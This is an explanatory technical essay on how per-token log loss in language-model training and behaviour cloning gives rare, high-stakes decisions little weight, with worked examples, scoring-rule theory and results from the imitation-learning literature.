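# How per-token log loss treats rare, consequential decisions

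## What log loss measures and what it leaves out

Log loss, also called cross-entropy loss, measures how well a model predicts a recorded sequence of choices. At each point in the record, the model assigns a probability to each available option, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the option that came next. Language models learn by reducing this loss as they predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many systems that drive cars or move robot arms by copying people also learn by reducing log loss.

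This kind of copying is called behaviour cloning. Someone records what a demonstrator did in each situation, and supervised learning fits a model, the imitator, to the recorded pairs of situation and action. *Imitation Learning* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2022) counts ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon University project on a self-driving land vehicle, among the earliest well-known work on learning from demonstrations, and dates a formal definition of behaviour cloning to 1999. A language model that learns from human writing fits the same description if the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

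In both settings, each step (one prediction or one action) enters the loss once. Some steps determine the outcome and most do not, but the loss has no term that distinguishes them. It is not obvious that this omission does harm.

### From a record to a number

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score for every token in its fixed vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) traces this calculation down to the code of nanoGPT, a small training program. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.010, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.605. The loss has no upper limit,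 so it can be very large when the model is nearly certain of a wrong token.

The loss of a whole text x₁, x₂, …, x_K is the sum over its tokens:

L = −[ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_K | x₁, …, x_K₋₁) ]

The bar means "given", so each token's probability depends on everything before it. As *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out, multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the entire text, so the sum of the losses is minus the logarithm of that probability. The sum has this meaning because every token's loss counts equally.

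Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, write the same sum with an adjustable weight on each token's term, and note that in most cases developers set every weight to 1. They also list their long-context model's loss on each token in a phrase from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, "inspired by the prints in one of Melquíades' books". "Inspired" has a loss of 8.75, a probability of about 1 in 6,300. The loss is 7.82 for "prints", 4.54 for "one", and only 0.02 for "of". The name is split into four tokens. "Mel" has a loss of 3.76, and the other three have almost none, since little else could follow.

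The losses on the thirteen tokens add up to about 27.3, or 2.1 per token. (The same average over a whole test text is its log-perplexity.) Four of the tokens account for nine tenths of the total. Counting tokens equally gives each token's loss the same weight, but the losses themselves can be very unequal. A single decision can also span several tokens. Here, the author's choice of one name adds four terms to the sum.

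### Frequency as the weight

For behaviour cloning the formula is the same, with situations s and actions a in place of tokens:

L = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the imitator gives to action a in situation s. Take a ten-minute drive, recorded at ten steps a second. That makes 6,000 steps. Suppose that 5,999 of them are small steering corrections and one is the decision to brake for a pedestrian. (Real braking would fill several steps, but one keeps the arithmetic plain.)

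Now group the steps by situation and divide by their number. If f(s) is the fraction of steps on which situation s occurs, the average loss becomes

average loss = Σ f(s) × (average loss in situation s)

and the weight of a situation is simply its frequency. The pedestrian has a weight of 1 in 6,000, so that a tiny improvement on every steering correction can outweigh a large error at the crossing.

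In *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) analyse a robot that learns by imitating a teacher's demonstrations of several distinct behaviours. They split the recorded data into one subset per behaviour and show that the training objective weights each behaviour's mismatch with the imitator by that behaviour's share of the data. They find this partly reasonable, since a robot should be better at what it meets more often. But frequency need not indicate importance. They give the example of driving data, which consist mostly of everyday conditions and include very few cases such as a jaywalking pedestrian.

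How often a decision appears in the training data depends in large part on how long it lasts. *ProgressFlip* (2026) divides robot tasks into stages and writes the ordinary loss as a sum in which each stage's weight is its fraction of the recorded frames. At a constant frame rate, if a robot spends twenty seconds reaching for a peg and half a second lining it up, the reach gets forty times as much weight as the alignment. Wordiness has the same effect in text. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which deals with programs that operate web pages, notes that when such a program learns from full responses, a token of the action it will execute has the same weight as a token of the filler reasoning beside it.

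### The case for log loss

Log loss is a very good target in one important respect. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Log loss is strictly proper, a result they credit to a 1952 paper by Good.

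Suppose a driver turns left at a certain fork on 70% of days. An imitator that gives "left" a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.611 there. The expected loss is 0.693 at a probability of 0.5, 0.765 at 0.9, and 1.389 at 0.99. It rises whether the imitator's probability is too high or too low.

Waghmare and Ziegel present a theorem that the expected loss over all situations reaches its minimum only when the forecast matches the true probabilities in essentially every situation that can occur. *TokenPB* (2026) gives a three-line proof for log loss. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) makes the corresponding point for text, where the minimum requires a match at every next-token prediction. The situation with the pedestrian may have a weight of only 1 in 6,000, but because that weight is above zero, an imitator that is wrong about pedestrians has not reached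 the minimum.

The guarantee applies at the minimum, which real training doesn't reach. Helm and colleagues similarly concede that equal weights would be preferable with infinite data, but that data are finite in practice. Away from the minimum, the choice of loss matters. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited evaluation data.

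A high loss at a step does not by itself show that a model has learned that step badly. Expected log loss is the sum of the demonstrator's entropy (how unpredictable the demonstrator's behaviour is) and a penalty for the gap between the imitator's probabilities and the true ones. The imitator that gives "left" exactly 0.7 has learned everything there is to learn about the fork, but its expected loss is still 0.611, all of it from the driver's entropy. At a red light where every recorded driver stops, an imitator that gives stopping a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.105, all of it from the gap. If it picks its actions according to its probabilities, it runs one red light in ten.

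### Stakes

The red light is worse than the fork because of the outcome. Describing the outcome requires a quantity from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines Q(s, a) as the expected return after taking action a in situation s and then following a given policy, or rule for choosing actions. If the only reward comes at the end and is not discounted for delay, Q(s, a) is the expected final outcome.

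A drive scores 1 if nobody is harmed and 0 otherwise. On an empty road, nudging the wheel slightly left or slightly right has a Q of almost 1, because the next correction undoes either nudge. When a pedestrian steps out, braking might have an illustrative Q of 0.99 and carrying on a Q of 0.3. The stakes of a step are how much Q changes with the action, which is close to zero on the empty road and 0.69 when the pedestrian steps out.

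How much is at stake in a decision depends on which actions one compares. A driver on any two-way road could swerve into oncoming traffic, so if every possible action counts, nearly every step of the drive has enormous stakes, and stakes hardly distinguish one step from another. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers only small deviations from the demonstrator's action. It calls a situation critical if some such deviation makes failure much more likely, and forgiving if none does.

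Critical moments can look uneventful. When a robot picks up a hammer, the most critical phase by one measure is aligning the gripper over the handle, before it touches anything. Once the gripper is well aligned, the grasp tolerates error. Two older measures, which compare Q across all actions, did not identify the alignment phase as critical. I think comparing all actions is too broad for imitators, whose mistakes are mostly close to the right action, and I would reserve "critical step" for a step where a plausible wrong action can spoil the outcome. Even then, the stakes depend partly on who acts next, since a good driver recovers from a wobble that a bad one might not.

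The formula for the loss contains the recorded actions and the probabilities that the imitator gave them, but not Q. Two towns could have identical driving logs even if the figures stepping off the kerb were people in one and foam dummies in the other, where drivers brake out of habit. Failing to brake would be a catastrophe in the first town and a nuisance in the second, yet any given imitator would have the same loss in both.

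For many purposes this is the method's attraction, because reward functions are often hard to write. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes behaviour cloning as learning a mapping from situations to actions without explicitly modelling a reward function. Zheng and colleagues give the example of swimming and walking, which people learn almost entirely from demonstration and which are difficult to describe mathematically. Q also affects the data indirectly. A careful driver brakes because carrying on is dangerous, and an imitator that matched the driver perfectly would be just as cautious. But the data don't show which mismatches would have serious consequences.

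A mistake with serious consequences can add very little to the loss. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a driving simulator, in which a recorded car waits at a red light and moves off when the light turns green. The driver's action equals the previous action at every step except the one where the car starts moving. An imitator that repeats the last action therefore makes a single error on the recording, but when it controls the car, it never moves. The paper uses squared error rather than log loss, but squared error also counts every step once. Feedback is part of the problem, because when the imitator controls the car, the last action it repeats is its own.

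### Rare, hard and consequential

Rarity, difficulty and importance are different properties, and a step can have any of them without the others. Describing the pedestrian as a rare, difficult, important case therefore makes three separate claims.

A situation's rarity depends only on how often it occurs. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at Waymo, the robotaxi company, for unusual and challenging scenes such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, or furniture on the road. Their automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers cut the share to 0.03%. Even within those miles, few steps may be critical. Many unusual scenes also don't affect what a driver should do. *nuReasoning* (2026), another driving dataset, grades clips from 1 to 10 and reserves grades 3 and 4 for conditions that are noteworthy but irrelevant to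 the car's behaviour. A hot-air balloon beside the motorway would presumably get one of these grades, because the driver carries on as usual and a model trained to imitate drivers can predict that.

A rare situation does not always call for a rare action. *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares an ordinary imitation model with one whose training gives more weight to uncommon combinations of acceleration and steering. That method would give extra weight to a sharp turn into an empty car park, even though little depends on it. It might do little to improve braking for a pedestrian, because braking is common even when the reason for it is rare.

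A word can be hard to predict even when little depends on it. The word "one" in the García Márquez phrase has a loss of 4.54, and Helm and colleagues class it as inherently hard. They did not measure the consequences of each word, but a reader would hardly notice if the prints had come from "some" of the books. Similarly, the choice at the fork in the road may be hard to predict but matters little if both branches lead home. A step can also be hard in the sense that the skill takes long to learn. Parekh and colleagues contrast throwing a ball at a moving target with dropping it into a large bin. Throwing is harder to learn and demands more precision, so equal losses on the two tasks would not mean equal success.

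Finally, a decision can be consequential without being rare or hard to predict. Drivers stop at red lights on almost every trip through a city, and almost any imitator can predict that they will, yet running a red light can kill somebody.

People probably confuse stakes with frequency or loss because stakes are harder to measure. Anyone with the data can count how often a situation occurs, and anyone with a model can compute the loss at each step. Measuring stakes requires knowing what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted differently, which the recording doesn't show. People therefore often use frequency and loss in place of stakes, and an argument about consequential steps can become one about rare or surprising steps without anyone noticing. The remaining questions are when counting every step equally makes an imitator worse at producing good outcomes, and whether imitators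 really do learn critical steps worst.

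## When equal weighting goes wrong in theory

An imitator that can match the demonstrator exactly loses nothing from equal weighting. To see why, give each situation s an adjustable positive weight w(s) in the training objective:

weighted loss = Σ w(s) × f(s) × (average loss in situation s)

Suppose some setting of the imitator's parameters reproduces the demonstrator's probabilities in every situation. Because log loss is strictly proper, that setting minimises the average loss in each situation, and so also minimises the weighted sum, whatever the weights are. For example, if the demonstrator always brakes for pedestrians, the best imitator does too, whether situations with pedestrians carry one six-thousandth of the total weight or half of it.

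Giving pedestrians a hundred times their usual weight is like judging the imitator in a town where pedestrians step out a hundred times as often. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift, meaning that the mix of situations changes but the right response to each one stays the same. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reviews attempts to correct for it with weights, starting from a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Training without weights leads to the true model if the learner can represent it. Otherwise, it leads to the closest fit for the old mix of situations, which can be very different from the best model for the new one.

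Weights can even hurt when an exact fit is possible. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, unweighted training needs less data than weighted training. Heavy weights make the fit depend on the peculiarities of a few examples.

### Imitators that fall short

Equal weighting can therefore do harm only if the imitator has too few parameters, too little data or too little training to match the demonstrator.

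Weights can't always make up for a shortage of data. If a critical situation occurs in one drive out of 100, there is a 37% chance that 100 recorded drives won't include it, and no weight can increase the influence of a missing example. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) analyse an imitator that copies the recorded choices wherever it has a record and acts at random elsewhere. If the recordings come from an expert, the imitator does worse than the expert only because of situations missing from the recordings.

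Limits on capacity and training, by contrast, can force a model to match the demonstrator less well in one place to match it better in another. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early statement of the concern about imperfect imitators in *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital. He considers a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its main attraction is safety, because a perfect copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would. But Christiano expects that most realistic systems won't be able to mimic people exactly in any rich domain, and the guarantee doesn't hold for a system that only approximates them.

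His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds in about three seconds in 95% of attempts, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot's best imitation of the person is to fail every time.

Log loss has the same flaw. Suppose each attempt is a single action, and the robot has a tiny fixed probability of fast success, which keeps the loss finite. The rest of its probability is split between slow success and failure. Failure makes up 5% of the person's recorded attempts and slow success makes up none, so moving probability from slow success to failure always lowers the loss, even though anyone would want the robot to succeed slowly rather than fail.

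Christiano later explained that he was mostly thinking of AIs that imitate a team made up of a person and AI assistants, which is harder than imitating one person. He had proposed training an AI to imitate the team, giving the person the new AI as an assistant, and repeating the process. Each round makes the team more capable, so a model of fixed size must eventually fall behind. The essay is therefore weaker evidence about models that imitate ordinary human behaviour, which may be within their reach. But a model's abilities can differ from its target's even when the target isn't a superhuman team. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a follow-up, Christiano expects practical AI systems to be very powerful in some respects and subhuman in others.

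### One critical step in a thousand

The block-stacking robot can't perform the right action at all. A subtler problem arises when an imitator could learn any of the steps but only has the capacity to improve on some of them.

In a hypothetical task of 1,000 steps, the demonstrator always takes the right action. On 999 ordinary steps, the imitator gives the right action a probability of 0.99, and a mistake does no damage. On one critical step, it gives the right action a probability of 0.5, and a mistake ruins the task. The loss is 0.01005 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) on each ordinary step and 0.693 nats on the critical step.

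Suppose the imitator has the capacity to make only one of two improvements. Raising the probability on each of the 999 ordinary steps from 0.99 to 0.991 reduces the total loss by 999 × ln(0.991/0.99), or about 1.01 nats. Raising the probability on the critical step from 0.5 to 0.99 reduces it by ln(0.99/0.5), or about 0.68 nats.

| Imitator | Total loss (nats) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Before any improvement | 10.73 | 50% |
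| Ordinary steps raised to 0.991 | 9.72 | 50% |
| Critical step raised to 0.99 | 10.05 | 99% |

Training that minimises log loss would improve the ordinary steps, and the imitator would still fail half the time. But the two options are fairly close. If the available improvement had raised the ordinary steps only to 0.9906, fixing the critical step would have reduced the loss more. Giving the critical step a weight of 1.5 would also have reversed the choice.

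The result is much more lopsided if the critical step occurs in only one sequence out of 100. Improving the ordinary steps, which occur in every sequence, still saves about 1.01 nats per sequence. Improving the critical step saves an average of 0.0068 nats, about 150 times less, so the critical step would need a weight of about 150 to reverse the choice. Robot recordings can have the same imbalance when some behaviours take up far more time than others.

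The example assumes that both improvements use the same amount of capacity. In practice the amounts differ, and an imitator would do best to favour the improvements that reduce the loss most for the capacity they use. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare this to a knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. In their theory, each extra bit of capacity that a model uses to memorise a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up. If the same bit would lower the loss more when used for ordinary text, the best model does not learn the fact at all.

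Gu and colleagues tested this by training language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of the training text, and began to improve steadily only when their share passed 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, recall was almost zero at a share of 30% and about 80% at 40%. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

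Discarding some of the biographies did help, because each remaining one then appeared more often. In one set of runs with the larger model, keeping only 56% of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to about 40%. Accuracy depended mainly on how often each fact appeared, as the theory predicts.

These experiments show that a model trained on the average loss can learn nothing about something it has seen thousands of times. Larger models could learn rarer facts, and the trend implies that the frequency threshold is about 14 times lower for a model ten times the size. Invented biographies may also overstate the problem for decisions, because someone's birthplace doesn't follow from anything else in the training text, so a model has to use capacity to store each one. A driving model that can already recognise people and brake may need very little extra capacity to brake for a pedestrian.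 However, Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold for a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line between two points.

### How much error an average can hide

A simple limit applies to any imitator, however it came to have its errors. Let L be the average loss over all steps, and let the steps of interest make up a fraction p of them. Their average loss is ℓ, and that of the remaining steps is m. Then

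L = p × ℓ + (1 − p) × m

A log loss over discrete choices can't be negative, so m is at least zero, and ℓ is at most L/p.

In the example with 1,000 steps, L is 0.0107 and p is 0.001, so a loss of up to 10.7 on the critical step is consistent with the average, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 46,000 for the right action. If the critical step occurs in one sequence out of 100, L is almost unchanged and the limit is about 1,000 nats, which is too high to be useful in practice. The average loss alone would guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 on one step in a thousand only if L were 0.00001 or less, roughly a thousandth of its value in the example.

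L/p is an upper bound that the imitator reaches only if it has no loss anywhere else. The actual loss on the critical step was 0.693, far below 10.7. For language models the bound is also too high because much of their loss comes from the unpredictability of human writers and can't be shifted onto critical steps. Subtracting the demonstrator's entropy from the loss gives a tighter bound. The remaining gap between the imitator's probabilities and the true ones is never negative in any situation, so an average gap of G permits a gap of at most G/p on a fraction p of the steps. G is hard to compute for human text because it requires an estimate of the demonstrator's entropy.

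### From mismatch to outcome

The performance difference formula gives the exact relation between an imitator's mismatches and its results. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, credit it to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002. Let n(s) be the average number of times that the demonstrator meets situation s in one sequence, let D(a | s) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a there, and let π(a | s) be the imitator's probability. The demonstrator's expected outcome minus the imitator's is

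shortfall = Σₛ n(s) Σₐ [D(a | s) − π(a | s)] × Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) assumes that the imitator chooses every action after a.

The formula comes from imagining that the demonstrator starts a task and hands over to the imitator partway through. The expected outcome is the imitator's if the handover happens at the start, and the demonstrator's if it never happens. Delaying the handover by one step changes who chooses a single action, so the expected outcome changes by the difference between their probabilities for each action times the Q of that action, summed over all actions. Adding up these changes from the first step to the last gives the shortfall.

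In the same notation, the expected log loss of one sequence is

log loss = Σₛ n(s) Σₐ D(a | s) × [−log π(a | s)]

Both formulas count each situation as often as the demonstrator meets it. Frequency is therefore a legitimate part of the weight.

A situation adds to the shortfall only if its actions differ in Q, which means the step has stakes. If every action has the same Q, the situation adds nothing, because the differences between the two sets of probabilities sum to zero. Log loss can be large even when the stakes are zero. In the example with 1,000 steps, the ordinary steps contribute 94% of the log loss, but the critical step contributes the entire shortfall, which is (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0) = 0.5.

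The shortfall also grows in proportion to the mismatch, but log loss does not. The shortfall can be negative if the imitator makes fewer mistakes than the demonstrator. The imitator then has better outcomes but a higher expected loss than an exact copy of the demonstrator.

In this formula, an imitator's poor recovery from mistakes appears as higher stakes. Viano and colleagues also use a reversed version, which counts the situations the imitator meets and uses the demonstrator's Q. Poor recovery then appears as more time spent in bad situations. Both versions give the same total, but recordings of the demonstrator provide the situations for only the first version.

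*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) uses a common method to bound the shortfall, replacing the stakes of every situation with the largest stakes in any situation. The bound is valid but discards potentially useful information about which steps are critical. Kumar and colleagues show, for example, that offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded rewards as well as recorded actions, can need less data than behaviour cloning when only a small share of situations are critical.

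Viano and colleagues tested whether a small imitator does better if it aims to match the demonstrator's results instead of every choice. Their method, OVI, estimates the value of actions without access to the rewards, and queries the demonstrator about what to do in situations the imitator itself reaches. On simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from a network 64 units wide, OVI outperformed behaviour cloning, and the advantage was largest when the imitator's network was much narrower than the demonstrator's. We would expect this if copying choices of equal value uses up capacity, but OVI also had the benefit of querying the demonstrator. Viano and colleagues prove that recordings alone do not in general allow the same saving in capacity, so an imitator can't always work out the stakes from an ordinary dataset.

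### Why rare steps still get learned

The example with 1,000 steps compares two finished improvements, but training consists of many small adjustments, each of which changes the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The size of an adjustment depends on the gradient, the slope of the loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives the slope with respect to an action's score as the probability the model assigned to that action, minus 1 if it is the recorded action. For the recorded action, the slope is −0.5 on the critical step and −0.01 on an ordinary step, so a single critical step pushes the scores fifty times as hard as a single ordinary step.

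If the 999 ordinary steps all pushed the same parameters in the same direction, their combined push would be about 10, or twenty times that of the critical step. But different steps push partly on different parameters, and their push weakens as the imitator improves. When the ordinary steps each reach a probability of 0.9995, their combined push is about 0.5, the same as that of the critical step. With enough capacity and training, the imitator learns the critical step too.

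Steps that are merely unpredictable compete even less. Once an imitator gives "left" its true probability of 0.7 at the fork, each left turn by the driver pushes it towards "left" by 0.3, and each right turn pushes it towards "right" by 0.7. The driver turns left on 70% of days, so the pushes cancel on average and the fork only adds some noise to training.

Log loss also rises steeply when the imitator gives a recorded action a probability near zero. If the imitator in the example had started with a probability of 0.0001 on the critical step, raising it to 0.5 would have reduced the loss by 8.5 nats, far more than the 1.01 nats possible on the ordinary steps. Log loss therefore protects well against an imitator that rules out the right action altogether.

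Log loss gives a model much less incentive to become reliable than to stop treating the right action as very unlikely. Raising the probability of the right action from 0.0001 to 0.5 increases the chance of success by 50 percentage points and reduces the loss by 8.5 nats. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 adds another 49 points but reduces the loss by only 0.68 nats. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 removes nine tenths of the remaining failures but reduces the loss by only 0.009 nats. If capacity is limited, the likely result is an imitator that gives the right action substantial probability on critical steps but doesn't take it reliably.

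The training algorithm affects how much rarity slows learning. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, show that in a simple model the gradient for a word is roughly proportional to the word's frequency times one minus the probability the model gives the word when it is correct. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. In an idealised version of the problem, the time it takes to reach a given loss on a word is inversely proportional to the word's frequency, so a word a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long.

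Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models, divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's gradients. Kunstner and colleagues study a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of the gradient. In the same idealised problem, it learns rare and common words at the same rate. When they trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency.

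This removes one reason to expect rare steps to go unlearned, but it may help less with rare situations than with rare words. In the simple model, each word has its own parameters, which Adam can rescale separately. A driving model, however, uses many of the same parameters to brake when a pedestrian steps out as it does to brake at every junction. Adam can't rescale the pedestrian's gradient separately unless some parameters deal mainly with pedestrians. Faster training also doesn't add capacity, and Gu and colleagues' models still ignored the biographies after thousands of repetitions.

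### Weighting situations and weighting actions

If training neglects critical steps, the obvious remedy is to give them more weight. The effect depends on whether the weight is attached to the situation or to the action the demonstrator took.

A weight on a situation multiplies the loss of every action recorded there by the same factor. As shown above, this does not change the optimum for an imitator capable of an exact fit. The weight is added to change which mismatches are worth removing for an imitator with limited capacity. In the example, a weight of 1.5 on the critical step is enough to raise the chance of success from 50% to 99%, but it leaves the ordinary steps at 0.99.

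A weight on an action changes the target itself. Within one situation, the weighted loss is

−Σₐ w(a) × D(a | s) × log π(a | s)

Dividing each product w(a) × D(a | s) by the sum of all of them gives a new set of probabilities. The weighted loss is an ordinary log loss measured against these new probabilities, multiplied by a constant, so its minimum is at

π(a | s) = w(a) × D(a | s) / Σ_b w(b) × D(b | s)

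Suppose a driver brakes 10% of the time in a certain situation, and a developer gives braking a weight of 9 and not braking a weight of 1. Multiplying each frequency by its weight gives 0.9 for both. An imitator that minimises this weighted loss therefore brakes half the time, even with unlimited data and capacity.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, derive the same rule for classifiers and test it on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of them labeled as pneumonia. With equal weights, the network's predicted probabilities of pneumonia matched the actual rates. With heavier weights on pneumonia, the predicted probabilities were too high, by about the amount the rule predicts. At a weight of 99 to 1, the rule turns a true probability of 2% into a predicted one of 67%. Because the distortion is predictable, Caplin and colleagues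 could reverse it to recover accurate probabilities from the weighted network. A developer who knows the weights can make the same correction to an imitator's probabilities before it acts.

Action weights distort the imitator's target only in situations where the demonstrator does different things on different occasions. If a driver always brakes in some situation, not braking has a probability of zero, and multiplying that by a weight still gives zero, so the imitator's target is still to brake every time. Most of the text that language models learn from does involve this kind of variation.

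Weights on situations and weights on actions are easy to confuse in practice. A weight is on the situation if it depends only on the text before a token, and on the action if it depends on the token itself, for example on its rarity. A weight that increases with the token's loss is also a weight on the action, because the loss depends on which token came next. At the fork, "right" has a higher loss than "left", so this weight would push an accurate imitator towards turning right too often.

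Weights can also fail to have a lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that when a deep network can classify all its training examples correctly, weights influence it early in training but matter less with each further pass through the data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a similar early effect on image classifiers. Both found that weights had more influence when combined with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, but not when combined with dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training. A network that can fit all its training examples will do so whatever their weights, but it may still make mistakes in new critical situations.

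During their main phase of training, language models typically see most of their text only about once, and the same words can have many different continuations. They therefore never fit the text perfectly, and weights can keep influencing what they learn. Fine-tuning often makes several passes through a small dataset, which is closer to the conditions under which Byrd and Lipton saw the influence of weights fade.

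## What theory guarantees for imitators trained on log loss

Weighting every token equally can hurt an imitator that performs worse than its demonstrator, so it matters how large a gap training on log loss can leave. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove a limit on this gap, which is the strongest theoretical defence of log loss. If the imitator is able to represent the demonstrator's behaviour, enough demonstrations bring its results close to the demonstrator's, and longer tasks don't necessarily require more demonstrations.

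### Comparing whole sequences

The proof compares complete sequences, such as whole drives or whole documents. Let D(τ) be the probability that the demonstrator produces the sequence τ, and π(τ) the probability that the imitator does. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

h² = Σ_τ [√D(τ) − √π(τ)]²

h² is 0 if the demonstrator and imitator produce the same sequences with the same probabilities, and 2 if they never produce the same sequence. Some textbooks halve it. If every sequence contains one critical step, where the demonstrator is always right and the imitator is right 99% of the time, and the two match at every other step, h² is about 0.01.

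Foster and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an imitator that minimises log loss on n independent demonstrations satisfies

h² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

Π is the set of all imitators that training could produce, for example one for each setting of a network's parameters, and |Π| is their number. The set must include an exact copy of the demonstrator. δ is the chance that the demonstrations happen to be misleading. The bound grows only with the logarithm of |Π|, but that logarithm can still be large. A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 16 million settings, and the logarithm of that is about 11 million. With fewer demonstrations than that, the bound exceeds 2 and is useless. Foster and colleagues also give versions of the bound that count nearly identical imitators as one, which can be much tighter.

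The proof starts from the fact that the imitator with the lowest total log loss is the member of Π that gives the recorded sequences the highest probability. Training can therefore choose a candidate π at squared distance h² from the demonstrator D only if π gives the n recorded sequences at least as much probability as D does. On one random demonstration, the square root of π(τ)/D(τ) averages 1 − h²/2. Over n independent demonstrations, the product of these square roots averages (1 − h²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nh²/2). Because the product is never negative, the probability that it reaches 1, as it must for training to choose π, is at most its average. The probability that any candidate at least this far from D meets the same condition is at most |Π|e^(−nh²/2). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for h² gives the bound.

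The number of steps doesn't appear anywhere in this argument, because each demonstration counts as one observation however long it is.

### From distance to results

Let R be the range between the best and worst possible total outcomes. If the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator can lose at most R on a sequence where it departs from the demonstrator's choices, and nothing on the others. The shortfall is therefore at most R times the chance that it ever departs. Until the first departure, both would be in exactly the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. Foster and colleagues show that it is at most 4h², which gives

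shortfall ≤ 4R × h² ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Earlier analyses, which they trace to Ross and Bagnell in 2010, started from the share of individual steps on which the imitator errs. These analyses had to multiply that share by the length of the sequence, because an error on 0.1% of steps could mean one error in every sequence of 1,000 steps. The log loss of a sequence already includes all its steps, so the new bound doesn't need this extra factor. If rewards accumulate at every step, R grows with length, so the new bound grows in proportion to the length, while the old one grew with its square.

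The bound is weaker for a stochastic demonstrator, one that does different things in the same situation. Its main term is √(6σ²h²), where σ² is the expected squared difference between the Q of the demonstrator's chosen action and the average Q of its choices in that situation, summed over the sequence. σ² is never more than the variance of the demonstrator's final outcome, so it need not grow with sequence length either.

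The square root matters in practice. Suppose a demonstrator takes the right action half the time and the imitator does so 49% of the time. The imitator succeeds one percentage point less often, but the h² between them is only 0.0001. If the demonstrator were always right and the imitator were right 99% of the time, the loss would be the same but h² would be a hundred times larger. Small changes in the proportions of good and bad choices are hard to detect from data. Halving the main term takes four times as many demonstrations from a stochastic demonstrator, compared with twice as many from a deterministic one, and Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this slower rate in general.

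They also tested whether sequence length matters in practice. Their imitators copied neural networks that controlled a simulated walking robot and played the Atari game BeamRider. Sequences ranged from 50 to 500 steps, with rewards rescaled to keep the total the same. As the sequences got longer, the imitators' shortfall in reward hardly changed for the robot and shrank slightly in the game. During one training run on the robot, log loss on held-out demonstrations tracked the reward closely. With squared error, some imitators had about the same loss but very different rewards. This is good evidence for log loss on tasks of this kind, but a walking robot has to keep its balance throughout, so the test probably includes nothing like a single decision to brake in a ten-minute drive.

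### How length comes back

Longer tasks can also be more complicated. Foster and colleagues trained small language models to close brackets in the right order, and the shortfall increased with the length of the string. They attribute this to the more complex rule that longer strings require, which corresponds to a larger |Π| in the bound. Giving the imitator separate parameters for each step also enlarges |Π|, with log|Π| growing in proportion to the number of steps.

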